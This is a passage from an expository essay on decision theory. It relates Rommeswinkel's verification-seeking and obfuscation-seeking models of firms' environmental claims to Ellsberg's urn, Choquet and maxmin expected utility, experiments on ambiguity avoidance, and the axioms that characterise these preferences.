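| An opponent | 0 or 10 | Gamble | Gamble | Sure 4 |

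The directions differ because only Rommeswinkel's audience knows which act the firm took. It judges silence by the worst or best result of that act, so a wider spread of results makes silence worse for a verification seeker and better for an obfuscation seeker. In Ben-Porath and colleagues' model, the observer doesn't know which project the agent took, so secretly switching to a riskier one doesn't change how the observer interprets silence. It changes only what is revealed when there is proof.

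Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that gambling does limited harm when the agent controls the proof, since he always gets at least half of what the best project would have given him. The loss can come close to half. For example, an agent with a 1% chance of getting proof may choose a 1% chance of 100, worth 1 on average, over a sure 1.98. The harm from playing safe has no such limit if the agent cares only about the observer's belief. Suppose an opponent always has proof, and the agent chooses between a sure 4 and an even gamble on 0 or 100. If the observer expects the sure project, the agent gains nothing by gambling, because the opponent would publish a 0 and hide a 100. He therefore takes the sure 4 over a gamble that averages 50.

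That example has another possible outcome. If the observer expects the agent to gamble, the observer takes silence from an opponent who certainly has proof to mean that the result was 100. The agent then does gamble, for an average of 50. Which outcome occurs depends on what the observer expected at the start.

If the agent and the opponent are equally likely to get proof, the floor and the ceiling cancel out, and the agent picks the project that is best on average. Otherwise he takes too many risks if he is more likely to get proof, and too few if the opponent is. A company with a large sustainability department and no outside critics should therefore take too many risks, and one that keeps poor records and faces well-funded investigators should take too few. The agent also chooses better if he cares about the real result. If he gives it the same weight as the observer's belief, he gets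 at least 85% of the best possible payoff when only he may have proof, and at least half when only an opponent may.

### Which audience a firm faces

Audiences who estimate can also push a firm toward seeking verification. Ben-Porath and colleagues consider projects that differ in how likely they are to produce proof. Suppose one project always avoids 40 megatons but never yields proof, while another avoids 0 or 10 with even odds and always yields proof. If customers expect the firm to choose the second project, they infer from silence that the result was 0. A firm that chose the first project would therefore get credit for 0, so it chooses the second, which avoids 5 on average. This is the pull toward provable results that Rommeswinkel describes, and here customers are reasonable to assume the worst when the firm is silent. His model cannot represent this example directly because it treats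 the available proofs as the same for every act.

The audience may also be unable to estimate the result at all. The calculations above assume that customers know the probabilities of every result and agree with the firm about them. Rommeswinkel starts from the observation that people have not agreed on probabilities for the effects of an energy certificate. He argues that if a firm and its critics cannot settle beforehand which act is best, the critics can judge the firm only by the outcome. An audience without probabilities cannot compute the average result to expect from a silent firm, and it may instead use a rule about who has to prove what.

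Different audiences probably fit different models. Investors lose money when they misjudge a silent firm, so they have a strong reason to estimate what it hasn't disclosed. Regulators and courts often follow a burden of proof, whatever they privately believe. If a regulator required companies to prove their environmental claims, a firm with no proof could claim only the 10 megatons it could defend for certificates, not 100, and would choose Efficiency instead. Ordinary customers may neither estimate nor demand proof. If most of them never notice that a company has rewritten its target, as Tatlow's account suggests, they don't treat its silence as bad news, and unravelling never starts.

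## How these motives look like ambiguity aversion

With no way to prove anything, the firm in the emissions example chose to avoid 40 megatons for certain rather than use trees that it expected to avoid 46. It knew its own probabilities but acted as if it distrusted them. People make similar choices when they have no clear probabilities. Many prefer a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds, which economists call *ambiguity aversion*. The models economists built to describe this preference include verification seeking as a special case.

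### Ellsberg's urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion the chooser does not know. Someone will draw one ball. The chooser first chooses between winning $100 if the ball is red and winning $100 if it is black. She then chooses between winning $100 if the ball is red or yellow and winning $100 if it is black or yellow.

Many people bet on red in the first choice and on black-or-yellow in the second. They know the odds of both bets, 30 in 90 and 60 in 90. The odds of a bet on black could be anything from 0 to 60 in 90.

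No single assignment of probabilities to the colors fits both choices. Someone who bets on red because she suspects the urn holds few black balls must think red is more likely than black. She must then think red-or-yellow is more likely than black-or-yellow, because yellow adds the same amount to both, so she should bet on red-or-yellow in the second choice. The pattern also breaks the sure-thing principle. The two bets in each choice pay the same if the ball is yellow, so what they pay in that case should not affect her choice.

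Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that many reasonable people do not want to follow Savage's axioms in such situations. He thought their behavior was deliberate and orderly, and that a simple decision rule could describe it.

### Weights that do not add up

A *capacity* gives every event a weight between 0 and 1. An impossible event weighs 0, a certain event weighs 1, and an event weighs at least as much as any event it contains. Probabilities meet these conditions too, but the probability of black-or-yellow must also equal the probability of black plus that of yellow, whereas the weights in a capacity need not add up. A capacity that fits Ellsberg's pattern gives red a weight of 1/3, black and yellow 0 each, red-or-yellow 1/3 and black-or-yellow 2/3.

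In 1989 the economist David Schmeidler published a theory of choice that uses such weights, now called *Choquet expected utility*. Suppose an act has a utility of 9 if the ball is red, 6 if it is yellow and 3 if it is black. The chooser starts with 3, which she is sure to get. She gets at least 3 more if the ball is red or yellow, and that event has a weight of 1/3, so she adds 3 × 1/3 = 1. She gets another 3 if the ball is red, which also has a weight of 1/3, so she adds 1 again. The act is worth 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. If the weights were ordinary probabilities of 1/3 for each color, red or yellow would have a weight of 2/3, and the same steps would give the ordinary average, 3 + 2 + 1 = 6.

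Itzhak Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed another theory in the same year, *maxmin expected utility*. The chooser considers a set of probabilities possible, calculates an act's expected utility under each, and values the act at the lowest result. In the urn, red always has a probability of 1/3, while black can have any probability from 0 to 2/3. The worst case for the act just described is that all 60 unknown balls are black, which gives 1/3 × 9 + 2/3 × 3 = 5. Li (2020), in *Preferences for partial information and ambiguity*, values Ellsberg's four bets this way. A bet on red is worth 1/3 of the prize, black nothing, red-or-yellow 1/3 and black-or-yellow 2/3.

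The two theories agree here, though they do not always. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko write the same value in a third way. The chooser spreads a total weight of 1 over events according to what she knows. She puts 1/3 on red and 2/3 on black-or-yellow, without dividing the 2/3 between the two colors. She then takes the weighted average of the worst result in each event, which gives 1/3 × 9 + 2/3 × 3 = 5.

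### The same weights from missing proof

This third version is also the formula for verification seeking, which averages the worst results consistent with the best proof. Under verification seeking, the weight on an event is the probability that it will be the best proof.

Suppose everybody knows that the urn holds 30 balls of each color, so nothing about the odds is ambiguous. After the draw, a machine prints a receipt that says only whether the ball was red. The chooser's best proof is {red} if the ball is red and {black, yellow} if it isn't. She gets credit for winning a bet only if every color consistent with the receipt wins it. A bet on an event E, with the utility of the prize set to 1, is therefore worth

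ν(E) = μ{x : B(x) ⊆ E},

which is the probability that E happens and she can prove it.

| Bet wins on | Probability | Weight for a verification seeker | Weight for an obfuscation seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The verification seeker takes red in the first choice and black-or-yellow in the second. This is Ellsberg's pattern, although she knows exactly what is in the urn. Her weights would be the same if the other 60 balls were 59 black and 1 yellow, because she still could not prove that a black ball was black.

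The same method reproduces the firm's earlier values. With price quotes that can prove {s, t}, that event has weight 0.6, so trees are worth 10 + 60 × 0.6 = 46.

An obfuscation seeker weights an event by the probability that the opponent will be unable to prove it did not happen. If the receipt reads "not red", the opponent cannot rule out black, so a bet on black is worth 2/3. The obfuscation seeker therefore takes black in the first choice and red-or-yellow in the second. Someone who likes unknown odds, whom economists call *ambiguity seeking*, would make the same choices.

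Rommeswinkel proves that the resemblance is general. Formally, a person is ambiguity averse if, whenever she is indifferent between two acts, she likes a half-and-half mixture of them at least as much. A bet on black and a bet on yellow are each worth nothing to the verification seeker. If she puts half her stake on each, she wins half the prize whenever the ball is not red and can prove it, so the mixture is worth 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. To the obfuscation seeker, each bet is worth 2/3 but the mixture only 1/3, because she wins half the prize on either color and cannot claim to have won more. Rommeswinkel's axioms do not assume that the chooser likes or dislikes ambiguity, so these attitudes follow from the wish to prove or hide the outcome.

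### A mixture of proving and hiding

Rommeswinkel also shows the converse. Anyone who maximizes Choquet expected utility chooses as if she expected a mixture of situations where she has to prove that a good result happened and situations where she has to hide something.

The proof breaks a capacity into a weight m(E) for each event, starting with the smallest events. The weight of a single state is its capacity, and the weight of a larger event is its capacity minus the weights of all the smaller events inside it. The Choquet value of an act is the sum, over all events, of m(E) times the act's worst utility in E. In Ellsberg's urn, this recovers the weights of 1/3 on red and 2/3 on black-or-yellow.

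For some capacities, m(E) is negative. Subtracting the worst utility in an event is the same as adding the best one after reversing the sign of every utility, and Rommeswinkel interprets this as hiding. Once the weights are rescaled so that their sizes add up to 1, the formula is

U(a) = p Σ p⁺(E) min u(a(s)) + (1 − p) Σ p⁻(E) max [−u(a(s))],

where p is the probability of a proving situation, p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities of the events that the chooser may have to deal with in each kind of situation, and the minimum and maximum run over the states in E.

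This interpretation can be incoherent. Breaking up the obfuscation seeker's weights from the table gives m = 1/3 for red, 2/3 for black, 2/3 for yellow and −2/3 for black-or-yellow. After rescaling, she seems to expect to prove red with probability 1/7, black with probability 2/7 and yellow with probability 2/7, and to hide whether black or yellow came up with probability 2/7. But a third of the balls are red, so these cannot be the probabilities of what the draw will let her prove.

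Rommeswinkel objects to such cases because the evidence comes from a separate lottery unrelated to the state, whereas what people can prove should depend on what happened. He also finds it odd that someone would assume the worst about each of two events and the best about their union. He adds further axioms to rule this out. The simple formula with a maximum describes the obfuscation seeker's choices without any of these oddities, so the choices themselves are not the problem.

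Because utilities are reversed in the hiding situations, Rommeswinkel concludes that a chooser with one fixed ranking of consequences must seek either verification or obfuscation, but not both, which seems too strong. Someone who expects to have to prove her result with probability 0.7 and answer an opponent with probability 0.3 could use these probabilities to average the two columns of weights in the table. Black would then weigh 0.2, red 0.33, red-or-yellow 0.53 and black-or-yellow 0.67. She would maximize Choquet expected utility with a single ranking of consequences and show a milder form of Ellsberg's pattern, and only Rommeswinkel's further axioms rule her out.

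### The ball is usually shown

In the usual version of Ellsberg's experiment, everyone sees the color of the ball drawn. A verification seeker can then prove any result, so her weights equal her probabilities. A preference for verification therefore doesn't explain Ellsberg's pattern. Verification seeking has the same formula as ambiguity aversion, but it concerns what people can prove afterwards rather than what they know beforehand.

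Rommeswinkel notes that Choquet expected utility has become less popular as a model of ambiguity aversion, and suggests that it is better used to model choices with unobserved consequences.

It has trouble with some choices under ambiguity. *Randomization and ambiguity perception* (Akita and Nakamura, 2025) discusses an example by the economist Mark Machina. A box holds 100 balls, of which 50 are red or blue and 50 are green or purple, with the split within each pair unknown.

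| Bet | Red | Blue | Green | Purple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $200 | $100 | $0 |
| 2 | $100 | $100 | $200 | $0 |
| 3 | $0 | $200 | $100 | $100 |
| 4 | $0 | $100 | $200 | $100 |

Someone who dislikes ambiguity would naturally choose bet 2 over bet 1 and bet 3 over bet 4. The payoff of bet 2 depends on only one unknown proportion, that of green to purple, while the payoff of bet 1 depends on both. In *Information Gaps for Risk and Ambiguity*, Golman, Gurney and Loewenstein report that about half of the people in an experiment made these choices, and a little over a quarter made the opposite ones. Maxmin expected utility gives all four bets the same value, $50 if utility equals money, and most other models of ambiguity aversion cannot explain the pattern either. A verification seeker who could prove only which pair of colors the ball came from would also value each bet at $50, so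 verification seeking could not explain these choices if people also made them when the ball stayed hidden.

### Varying what is known and what is shown

An experiment could separate the two motives by independently varying what participants know about the urn and what they learn about the draw. Some participants would know that the urn holds 30 balls of each color, and others would know only that 30 are red. In each group, half would see the ball after the draw, and the other half would only ever learn whether it was red. The prizes would have to go to a charity, because participants who collected their own winnings could work out the color. The charity would receive one payment for all the participants together, so that nobody could work out the color from its accounts.

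Each participant would make Ellsberg's two choices. In the table, "Ellsberg" means choosing red and then black-or-yellow, and "reversed" means choosing black and then red-or-yellow. "None" means the choices fit some set of probabilities.

| Theory | Contents known, ball shown | Contents unknown, ball shown | Contents known, ball hidden | Contents unknown, ball hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | None | None | None | None |
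| Maxmin expected utility | None | Ellsberg | None | Ellsberg |
| Verification seeking | None | None | Ellsberg | Ellsberg |
| Obfuscation seeking | None | None | Reversed | Reversed |

The maxmin predictions do not depend on whether anyone sees the ball, since they depend only on acts and beliefs. The group that knows the contents but never sees the ball is the most useful, because it faces no ambiguity, so any Ellsberg pattern must come from not seeing the result. If people are both ambiguity averse and verification seeking, the pattern should appear in every group except the first.

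The experiment could also measure how strong the motive is if the experimenters openly replaced red balls with black ones. A strict verification seeker who will never see the ball would still bet on red if the urn held 1 red ball, 88 black and 1 yellow, because 1/90 is more than 0. Hardly anyone is likely to go that far. The number of red balls at which people switch to black would show how much less they value a result they cannot prove.

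These predictions do not distinguish a wish to prove the outcome to others from a wish to know it. Take the donor from Alaoui's model whose utility is the square root of the number of people saved when she sees the result, and let the prize be 100 lives. The urn holds 30 balls of each color, and she will learn only whether the ball was red. She values a bet on red at 1/3 × 10 = 3.33. If she bets on black, there is a 2/3 probability that the ball is not red, which leaves her with an even chance of having won and no way to find out. If she is doubt-prone, she values this unresolved chance at 7.07, so the bet is worth 4.71. She then chooses black, and also red-or-yellow, as an obfuscation seeker would. If she is curious and values the unresolved chance at 2.5, the bet on black is worth only 1.67, and she follows Ellsberg's pattern. Showing the ball to some participants in private would separate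 the curious from those who want to convince others, because it would satisfy only the curious.

Participants would also need someone to prove their results to, such as a partner who chose the charity. Those who never see the ball may suspect the experimenter of cheating, so an outsider should make the draw. The theories predict that participants in several groups will be indifferent, and they might then pick red out of habit. Paying slightly more for black and for red-or-yellow would break the indifference, although a test for obfuscation seeking would need the bonus on the other two bets.

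Rommeswinkel's paper is purely theoretical, so it contains no such test. Other researchers have varied who was watching the chooser, which is relevant to part of the question.

### Being judged

*Psychological sources of ambiguity avoidance* (Curley, Yates and Abrams, 1986) reports five experiments that tested six explanations of why people avoid ambiguous bets. The only proposed cause that affected choices in lotteries for money was people's expectation that others would evaluate their decision. This leads them to pick the option that seems easiest to justify, which is the least ambiguous one.

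According to PCI RR's *Reducing ambiguity in the psychological understanding of ambiguity avoidance* (2022), the rejected explanations for ambiguity avoidance included that people suspect ambiguous options are rigged against them and that they expect to judge themselves later. The second matters for donors, who may want proof for their own satisfaction. If people avoided ambiguity for that reason, expecting to judge themselves should have affected their choices in these experiments. PCI RR, which reviews studies before researchers collect data, also approved Yiu and Feldman's plan to repeat the key experiments with a large online sample.

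Experiments in the Netherlands support the idea that the audience matters. In one, 41 students chose between a 50% chance of €15 and an unknown chance of €16. Nineteen of them first had to write down their name and email address, because a member of the economics department might ask them to explain their choice. Of these, 15 preferred the known odds, compared with 11 of the 22 who stayed anonymous. The money was hypothetical and the groups were small.

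In the main experiment, only the chooser knew whether they had won. The experimenters offered 140 students a chance to win one of two films on DVD, each worth €7. Most students strongly preferred one film, but nobody else could guess which. Each student labeled one film X and the other O, drew a card from one of two stacks, and rolled a die to determine which film they got. Cards in the first stack had three X's and three O's. Cards in the second had an unknown number of each. Students who had written down their favorite film in front of the experimenter mostly chose the first stack, as in Ellsberg's experiment. When students kept their preference to themselves, most chose the second. Across all versions, secrecy made students about 31 percentage points less likely to choose the known odds. Making the unknown odds 50 cents cheaper had a smaller effect, about 20 points.

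Neither of Rommeswinkel's models predicts this. When the experimenter knows which film a student wants, anyone can see whether the student won. Verification seekers and obfuscation seekers would then consider only the probabilities, which are even for both stacks because the students attached the labels themselves. When the preference is secret, nobody can prove a win or a loss with either stack, so both kinds of chooser should again be indifferent. The students seem to have worried about how their decision would look. They may look foolish for having taken unknown odds if they lose, but can blame bad luck for a loss at known odds of one half. Known odds provide an excuse without proving anything about the result, like the consultants' reports that managers buy.

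One detail does resemble obfuscation. Students who had kept their preference secret later said which film they had wanted. Among those who had chosen the unknown odds and cared which film they got, significantly more than half claimed to have won their favorite, though the chance was even. There was no such excess among students who had chosen the known odds. Some of the first group seem to have given the more flattering answer, which nobody could disprove.

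In a third experiment, 63 people filled in a questionnaire on how much they feared that others would think badly of them. They then chose between an urn with known contents and one with unknown contents, knowing that the experimenter would read their decision aloud to a small group. The known urn was chosen by 73%. The more fearful half said they would pay €2.91 more for a bet on the known urn than for one on the unknown urn, compared with €1.28 for the other half. Both halves had an audience, so this experiment can't show whether ambiguity aversion would disappear without one.

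Friends may judge a donor's gift by whether it worked, which she often cannot prove, or by whether it was a sensible choice, which she can defend by citing the odds. A charity that publishes a reliable success rate helps her defend the choice even if it never reports what her own money did. A donor who prefers such a charity may look like a verification seeker, but the published rate would not help someone who follows Rommeswinkel's formula.

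### Questions people like to think about

Golman and colleagues' explanation of ambiguity aversion does not require an audience. They suppose that people have feelings about unanswered questions, and that betting on a question draws more attention to it. Betting on Ellsberg's black balls would make a person think about how many there are, which is unpleasant, so she bets on red. The theory also predicts that people will seek out ambiguity when they enjoy thinking about the question.

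They tested this prediction at an arts festival in Pittsburgh in 2017, where 193 people each received $25 to bet with. One group could bet on which of two local baseball players would get more hits in the next four weeks, and the other on which would strike out more often. A coin flip decided which player each person was betting on, so everyone had an even chance of winning. People bet an average of $17.43 on strikeouts and $2.39 more on hits. The researchers expected the difference to be larger among keener fans, but it wasn't.

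In a second experiment, 418 alumni of Carnegie Mellon University ranked bets on a coin flip against bets on how the university's departments would do in a national ranking. Some bets concerned two admired computer science programs. Others concerned biology and chemistry, which the experimenters described as in danger of dropping out of the top 50. Most people were ambiguity averse about both subjects, but 15.5% were more tolerant of ambiguity for the computer science bets, and 8.6% were more tolerant of it for the natural science bets. Of the 35 people who sought ambiguity for one subject and avoided it for the other, 33 sought it for computer science.

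In both experiments the results became public, so verification and obfuscation seekers would have cared only about the odds. The people who preferred the ambiguous computer science bets chose as an obfuscation seeker would if the rankings stayed secret. A donor who gives to a cause with very uncertain effects may likewise just enjoy thinking about the cause. The theory has no clear prediction for the groups in which the ball stays hidden, because Golman and colleagues treat observing the outcome as a separate action and leave it out of their analysis.

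### News that arrives in parts

Verification seekers and ambiguity-averse people differ in how they feel about partial information. Li studies someone who hears partial news before the final result and cannot act on that news. An expected-utility maximizer does not care about such news, but Li shows that a maxmin chooser can be worse off for hearing it.

Suppose such a chooser has bet on black-or-yellow in Ellsberg's urn, which is worth 2/3 to her without any news. She now expects to hear whether the ball is yellow. If it is, she has won. If it isn't, the ball is red or black, and in the worst case the urn holds no black balls, so the bet is worth nothing. Looking ahead, she also assumes the worst about her chance of hearing "yellow", that the urn holds no yellow balls, so her bet is now worth nothing. The two worst cases contradict each other, since the urn cannot lack both black and yellow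 balls, but she never has to compare them. A bet on red-or-yellow keeps its value of 1/3.

Li proves that maxmin choosers who update their beliefs and reason backward in this way never prefer partial news to none. This may also explain why people refuse medical tests. Li cites research in which 40% of adults from families with hereditary breast and ovarian cancer declined their results for a gene linked to the disease. Someone who doesn't dread bad news could still refuse such a test if it would leave the odds less clear than before. Under some other models of ambiguity aversion, however, people can like partial news.

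A verification seeker would not mind the news about the yellow ball. If she is going to see the ball anyway, she can prove the result, and her bet on black-or-yellow is worth 2/3 with or without the news. If she would otherwise have only the receipt showing whether the ball was red, a second receipt showing whether it was yellow helps her, because the two together identify the color. With 30 balls of each color, the value of her bet on black rises from 0 to 1/3.

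Two people who make identical choices from Ellsberg's urn may therefore react differently to an offer of information. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko cite an experiment by Kops and Pasichnichenko in which most ambiguity-averse participants placed a negative value on information. A verification seeker would never do so, because more proof never makes her worse off.

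## What choices among acts alone can reveal

An outside observer can rarely find out what a firm hopes to prove or hide, but can watch what it chooses. Rommeswinkel argues that a firm's ranking of acts is enough to show whether it seeks verification or obfuscation and which events it expects somebody to be able to prove.

The observer needs to know how the firm would rank a great many acts. A verification seeker that expects to have price quotes plants trees, and so does a firm that maximizes expected utility, so one choice from three options does not distinguish them. The observer has to know how the firm would rank even acts that nobody sells, such as one that avoids 100 megatons in state t and none in any other state. Savage's method of finding a person's probabilities has the same drawback. A real company makes only a few such choices a year from a short list, so the results below describe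 what an observer could learn from ideal data.

Suppose the firm answers every question honestly. For each event, the observer asks what certain reduction, in megatons, the firm would value as much as avoiding 100 megatons if the event occurs and none otherwise. If utility equals megatons avoided, the firm's weight on the event is the answer divided by 100. All four firms in the table believe that s has probability 0.55, t 0.05 and w 0.40.

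| Event | Expected utility | Verification seeker with quotes | Verification seeker with quotes and study | Obfuscation seeker, opponent can prove {s, t} and {w} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {s} | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| {t} | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| {w} | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| {s, t} | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| {s, w} | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| {t, w} | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 1 |

The columns differ, so these firms would reveal themselves. Rommeswinkel's axioms describe exactly which patterns of choice fit his two formulas.

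### Bets and averages

The first assumption is that the firm has a *biseparable preference*, a notion he takes from the economists Paolo Ghirardato and Massimo Marinacci. It concerns acts with only two results. Write γFβ for the act that gives the consequence γ in the states of event F and a worse consequence β in all other states. The assumption is that some function U reproduces the firm's ranking, that U never ranks an act below another that is no better in any state, and that

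U(γFβ) = ν(F) U(γ) + (1 − ν(F)) U(β),

where the weight ν(F) depends on the event but not on the stakes. Planting trees is an act of this kind, with 70 megatons on {s, t} and 10 otherwise. A weight of 0.6 on {s, t} makes it worth 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 10 = 46. Certificates have three different results, so the assumption leaves their value almost open.

The axioms also require at least one event with a weight strictly between 0 and 1. A verification seeker who will never have any proof gives a weight of 0 to every event that is not certain, so no event meets this requirement. The axioms therefore exclude this most extreme kind of verification seeker, although the formula covers it.

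The remaining axioms involve half-and-half mixtures of acts. Economists usually build these from lotteries with known odds, but Rommeswinkel notes that such lotteries are often unavailable where greenwashing is the issue. He uses *preference averages* instead, which find the consequence halfway between two others in utility. Let E be an event with a weight strictly between 0 and 1. The consequence z is the preference average of x and y if

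xEy ~ [xEz] E [zEy],

where ~ means "exactly as good as" and each pair of brackets stands for the sure consequence that is as good as the act inside.

For the verification seeker with quotes, let E be {s, t}, x be 70 and y be 10. The act on the left is worth 46. If z is 40, the first bracket is 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 40 = 58 and the second is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 10 = 28. The act on the right is then also worth 0.6 × 58 + 0.4 × 28 = 46, so 40 is the average. The weight of 0.6 cancels out, so the observer can find the average without knowing how likely the firm thinks E is. If the firm's utility were the square root of the megatons, the same procedure would give about 33.

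The mixture of two acts takes this average in each state. For a firm whose utility equals megatons, mixing Trees and Certificates gives 65, 85 and 10. The firm would get the same result by spending half its budget on each, provided that their unit prices don't depend on how much it buys. With any other utility function, splitting the budget is not the same as mixing the acts.

### Acts that rank the states alike

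Two acts are *comonotonic* if they never put two states in opposite orders. That is, if a is strictly better in one state than in another, b is at least as good there, and the same holds with a and b exchanged. The firm's three acts are comonotonic. Trees and certificates both do worst in w, trees do equally well in s and t, and Efficiency is the same everywhere. *Comonotonic independence* says that for comonotonic acts a, b and c,

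a ≿ b exactly when ½a ⊕ ½c ≿ ½b ⊕ ½c,

where ≿ means "at least as good as" and ⊕ marks the mixture.

With the quotes, certificates and Efficiency are each worth 40 to the verification seeker. When each is mixed with trees, certificates become 65, 85 and 10, worth 0.6 × 65 + 0.4 × 10 = 43, and Efficiency becomes 55, 55 and 25, also worth 43. The tree nursery from the earlier discussion of proof avoids 20 megatons if offsets are plentiful and 90 if they are scarce. When each is mixed with the nursery instead, certificates become 40, 60 and 50, worth 40, and Efficiency becomes 30, 30 and 65, worth only 30. The nursery does best in the state where certificates do worst, so it improves their worst case, while Efficiency had no bad case to improve.

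An expected-utility maximizer would obey the axiom for all acts, comonotonic or not. A verification seeker obeys it only when the acts share their bad states, because mixing them then leaves the worst state within each provable event unchanged. The first two assumptions produce Choquet expected utility, in which the weights of disjoint events need not sum to the weight of their union.

The nursery can also serve as a test when the observer already knows which studies researchers will carry out. In slides from January 2025, Rommeswinkel describes *cominimum independence*, which requires the independence axiom to hold for any acts that share a worst state inside every event on a given list. Suppose a public register will show whether offsets are plentiful or scarce, so that the firm will always be able to prove {s, t} or {w}. Certificates and the nursery share a worst state in each of these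 events, so mixing with the nursery should preserve the tie between Certificates and Efficiency. Certificates mixed with the nursery are worth 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 50 = 44, and Efficiency mixed with the nursery is also worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 65 = 44. If the tie broke, that would show that the firm does not expect to be able to prove scarcity.

### Sensitive events

The last two axioms are about evidence, although they mention only bets. An event E is *sensitive* if worsening the result in any state in E that matters makes a bet on E less attractive. In symbols, γEβ ≻ γ(E−F)β for every part F of E that matters, where ≻ means "strictly better than" and E−F is what remains of E without F. For the verification seeker with quotes, {s, t} is sensitive because dropping either state reduces the event's weight from 0.6 to 0, while {s, w} is not sensitive because its weight is already 0. A sensitive event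 is one that the firm can prove, or one made up of several such events.

*Proof conjunction* is the axiom that if events E and F are sensitive, their overlap is sensitive too. The reason is that a firm can combine its proofs. A firm violates the axiom if it will have the quotes in state s, the study in state w, and one or the other, decided by a coin toss, in state t. Its weight on {s, t} is 0.55 + 0.025 = 0.575, its weight on {t, w} is 0.425, and both events are sensitive. But a bet on their overlap, {t}, is worth nothing to this firm because it never holds both documents.

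*Proof sufficiency* takes two sensitive events E and F and any event A inside their union. If the firm finds a bet on the part of A in E exactly as good as a bet on the part of A in F, then it must find the half-and-half mixture of the two bets exactly as good as either. In terms of weights, this comes to

ν(A) + ν(A∩E∩F) = ν(A∩E) + ν(A∩F).

Suppose the firm has both the quotes and the study, so that it can prove {s, t}, {t, w} and {t}. It values avoiding 30 megatons on {s, t} and none otherwise at 0.6 × 30 = 18, and avoiding 40 megatons on {t, w} and none otherwise at 0.45 × 40 = 18. An equal mixture of the two avoids 15 megatons in s, 35 in t and 20 in w, and the firm values it at 0.55 × 15 + 0.05 × 35 + 0.4 × 20 = 18. Hedging between provable events gains the firm nothing, as it would for someone who maximizes expected utility.

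Hedging between unprovable events helps. With the quotes alone, a bet of 100 megatons on s and a bet of 100 megatons on t are each worth 0. An equal mixture of the two avoids 50 megatons whenever offsets are plentiful and is worth 30. This is consistent with the axiom because neither {s} nor {t} is sensitive.

Rommeswinkel's definition counts an event as sensitive if a bet on it gets worse whenever the bet loses a *nonnull* part, and an event is null if a bet on it alone is worth nothing. In standard theory a null event never affects anything, but for the verification seeker with quotes, w is null and still matters. If trees achieve 0 megatons in w instead of 10, their value falls from 46 to 42. Read literally, the definition makes {s, w} sensitive, because {s, w} has no nonnull part to lose. It makes {s} and {t} sensitive for the same reason. Proof sufficiency then rules out the hedging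 in the last example, so the axioms would exclude the firm they are supposed to describe. The paper calls an event *irrelevant* if changing an act's results there never changes how good the act is, and the theorems work if "nonnull" is replaced with "not irrelevant".

Obfuscation seekers need a mirror-image definition. An event is *reactive* if extending a bet on it to any further state that matters makes the bet more attractive. In the last column of the table, {w} is reactive, because adding s or t raises its weight from 0.4 to 1. The event {s} is not, because adding t leaves its weight at 0.6. The complement of a reactive event, such as {s, t} for {w}, is an event that the opponent can prove or a union of such events. Proof conjunction then requires the union of two reactive events to be reactive.

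### The two theorems

Rommeswinkel's first theorem states that a biseparable preference satisfies comonotonic independence, proof conjunction and proof sufficiency for sensitive events if and only if it is verification seeking. A preference is verification seeking if the verification formula reproduces the firm's ranking of acts for some set of verifiable events, some probabilities and some utility function. The second theorem characterizes obfuscation seeking in the same way, with reactive events in place of sensitive ones. The 2025 version of the paper had a further axiom, which amounted to assuming a dislike of ambiguity in the first theorem and a liking for it in the second. The 2026 version derives both attitudes from the other axioms.

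It is routine to show that anyone who follows the formula satisfies the axioms. Showing the converse requires constructing proofs from choices. The construction starts by breaking the Choquet weights into a weight m(E) for each event E, as in the earlier treatment of ambiguity, so that an act's value is the sum over all events E of m(E) times the act's worst utility in E.

Proof sufficiency then implies that unions of sensitive events are sensitive. By induction from single states to larger events, it also implies that no m(E) is negative, and that m(E) is positive only if E is sensitive and smaller sensitive events do not cover it. Rommeswinkel interpreted negative weights as hiding, so at this point in the argument the firm has no motive to hide any event.

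Suppose a state lies in two events that both have positive weight. By proof conjunction, their overlap is sensitive, so some event with positive weight contains the state and lies inside the overlap. Repeating this step gives each state that matters a single smallest event of positive weight that contains it, which is the state's best proof.

The last step of the proof turns the weights into probabilities. For the firm with quotes, m is 0.6 for {s, t} and 0.4 for {s, t, w}. The best proof is {s, t} in states s and t, and {s, t, w} in state w. State w therefore gets a probability of 0.4, and s and t share the other 0.6. Rommeswinkel's construction gives s and t 0.3 each. The firm in the example believes their probabilities are 0.55 and 0.05, but every act has the same value under either split.

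### What the observer learns

An observer who sees only the firm's choices among acts can identify its utility function up to the choice of zero point and unit, as in standard theory. The observer can also identify the verifiable events up to unions. If a firm can prove s when s is true and t when t is true, also having a document that proves only {s, t} would not change its choices, because it would always use the sharper proof. Finally, the observer can identify the probability of every verifiable event, every union of verifiable events, and the complements of all these.

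The choices of the firm with quotes reveal a probability of 0.6 for plentiful offsets and 0.4 for scarce ones, but not how the 0.6 is divided between s and t. If s has probability 0.55 and t has 0.05, certificates avoid 42 megatons a year on average and the firm is right to plant trees. If these probabilities are reversed, certificates avoid 62 megatons and planting trees avoids 16 fewer. The firm would make the same choices in either case, so the observer cannot calculate its welfare loss from them.

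The observer can learn more when more proof is available. With the study as well, the observer learns that {t} has probability 0.05 and {s, t} has probability 0.6, so s has probability 0.55, even though the firm can never prove s alone.

Choices also show which of two firms can prove more, even if their attitudes to risk differ. Suppose the firms agree on which states matter. If firm 1 can drop an event from a bet at no loss whenever firm 2 can, then firm 2 can prove everything that firm 1 can, again up to unions. The observer needs only one pair of consequences that both firms rank the same way.

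All this assumes that the observer already knows what kind of motive to look for. A firm that maximizes expected utility satisfies all the axioms. The formula represents it both as a verification seeker that can prove every state and as an obfuscation seeker whose opponent can prove every state. Yet the firm may have no documents and not care whether anything can be proved. A firm that expects to be able to prove s makes the same choices as one that doesn't mind whether it can.

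### Is anybody watching?

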